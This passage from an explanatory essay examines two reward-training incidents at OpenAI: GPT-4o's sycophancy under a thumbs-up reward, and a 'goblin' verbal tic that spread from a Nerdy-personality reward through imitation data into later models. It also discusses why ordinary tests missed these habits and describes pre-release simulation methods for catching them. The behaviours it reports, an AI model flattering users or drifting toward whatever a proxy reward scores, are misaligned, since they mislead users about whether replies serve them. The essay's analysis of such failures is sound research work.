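OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit could spread everywhere and still seem to belong mainly to one personality, because mentions may have started out far more common with the prompt. For example, a fivefold rise could take mentions from 100 to 500 per 10,000 replies with the prompt, but only from 1 to 5 without it.

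OpenAI proposes a feedback loop with five steps. The table sets out the evidence it gives that bears on each one.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to encourage the Nerdy personality |
| Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word | Creature replies tended to score higher in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| The model uses the word more often in the replies it writes during training | Mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy prompt |
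| Developers use some of those replies as examples for imitation training | GPT-5.5's imitation data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| The model uses the word even more readily | GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality |

The third step involves generalisation within a single round of training, which controlled tests have also found for other trained preferences. The fourth could carry the habit into later models, even after the original reward has gone. The same habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

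The evidence for the last step is the weakest. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its training may have included the Nerdy reward. Its mentions of goblins could have come from that reward, from the imitation data or from both. Comparing a model trained with the creature examples to one trained without them would show how much the loop contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

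The post does not say that human raters produced the Nerdy reward. The reward might have come from an AI judge with a rubric, a reward model trained on people's choices or something else. The case is good evidence of how a rewarded style can spread, but it doesn't show that any rater preferred mentions of goblins.

### Two different mistakes

The thumbs reward pushed GPT-4o towards a manner that users approved of, at least one reply at a time. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the training produced roughly the behaviour the reward favoured, and the mistake was treating a click as a sign that a reply had served the user well. It is less clear whether raters in general prefer agreement, since the preference varies a good deal between datasets. The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and goblins were an accidental marker of it. Better information about what users wanted might have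 helped with the GPT-4o mistake, but the goblin mistake needed a check on what the reward was scoring.

Another reason ordinary tests missed the goblins is that no falling test score or sudden jump in a training measure pointed to them. OpenAI also notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. If the word appeared needlessly in one reply in 1,000, a tester who read 200 replies would have an 18% chance of seeing it, and little reason to report it. A computer search of a million replies would find about 1,000 cases, but only if somebody had thought to search for goblins.

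Searching for particular words would not have been enough to detect GPT-4o's failure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting phrases can't show whether a model's agreement was warranted.

Identifying even a verbal tic requires some judgement. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how often an expression occurs and how often it occurs without good reason. In OpenAI's own search, most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. If 40 replies in 10,000 mention frogs and 36 of them answer questions about frogs, 0.4% of replies mention frogs but only 0.04% do so needlessly. In that case, a filter that removed every mention of frogs would mostly damage good answers.

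### How much incidents can show

Incidents involve real users and deployed models, which is an advantage over most of the experiments in earlier sections, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, and successive GPT-5 models differed in far more than how often they mentioned goblins. OpenAI's comparison of training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt comes closest to a controlled test, but it did not include a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

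The other difficulty is that OpenAI chose what to publish. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had released only general descriptions of its fixes for sycophancy, with no technical details or independent verification. It asked who had approved the update, which measures OpenAI had used and what threshold a model had to meet. Interviews with employees have answered some questions about the decision, but journalists can't rerun the training. The main evidence about the goblins is OpenAI's audit of its own data.

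OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method the company has since developed to look for such problems before a release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has a new model write another, and searches the new replies for faults. Across about 1.3 million conversations, its predictions of how often various faults would occur after release were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, it might predict that a fault would occur 15 times in 100,000 replies when it actually occurred 10 times.

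This method could reveal a habit that no single rating would catch, because it produces a large sample of realistic replies. But it currently generates only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a manner that develops over several new turns. Someone also has to decide which faults to look for. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists categories for this work that include harassment and emotional reliance, but not sycophancy, condescension or tone.

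Outside researchers generally can't use private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and usually predicted the real rates of faults to within a factor of about three. Outside researchers could use WildChat in this way to check new models for flattery or odd words. It would be less useful for habits that become tiresome over time, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

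Known incidents are also unrepresentative of failures in general. Users noticed the flattery because it was absurd and the goblins because they were strange. A chatbot that talked down to people who wrote in dialect could easily escape notice, and some of those people might give the condescending answer a thumbs-up.
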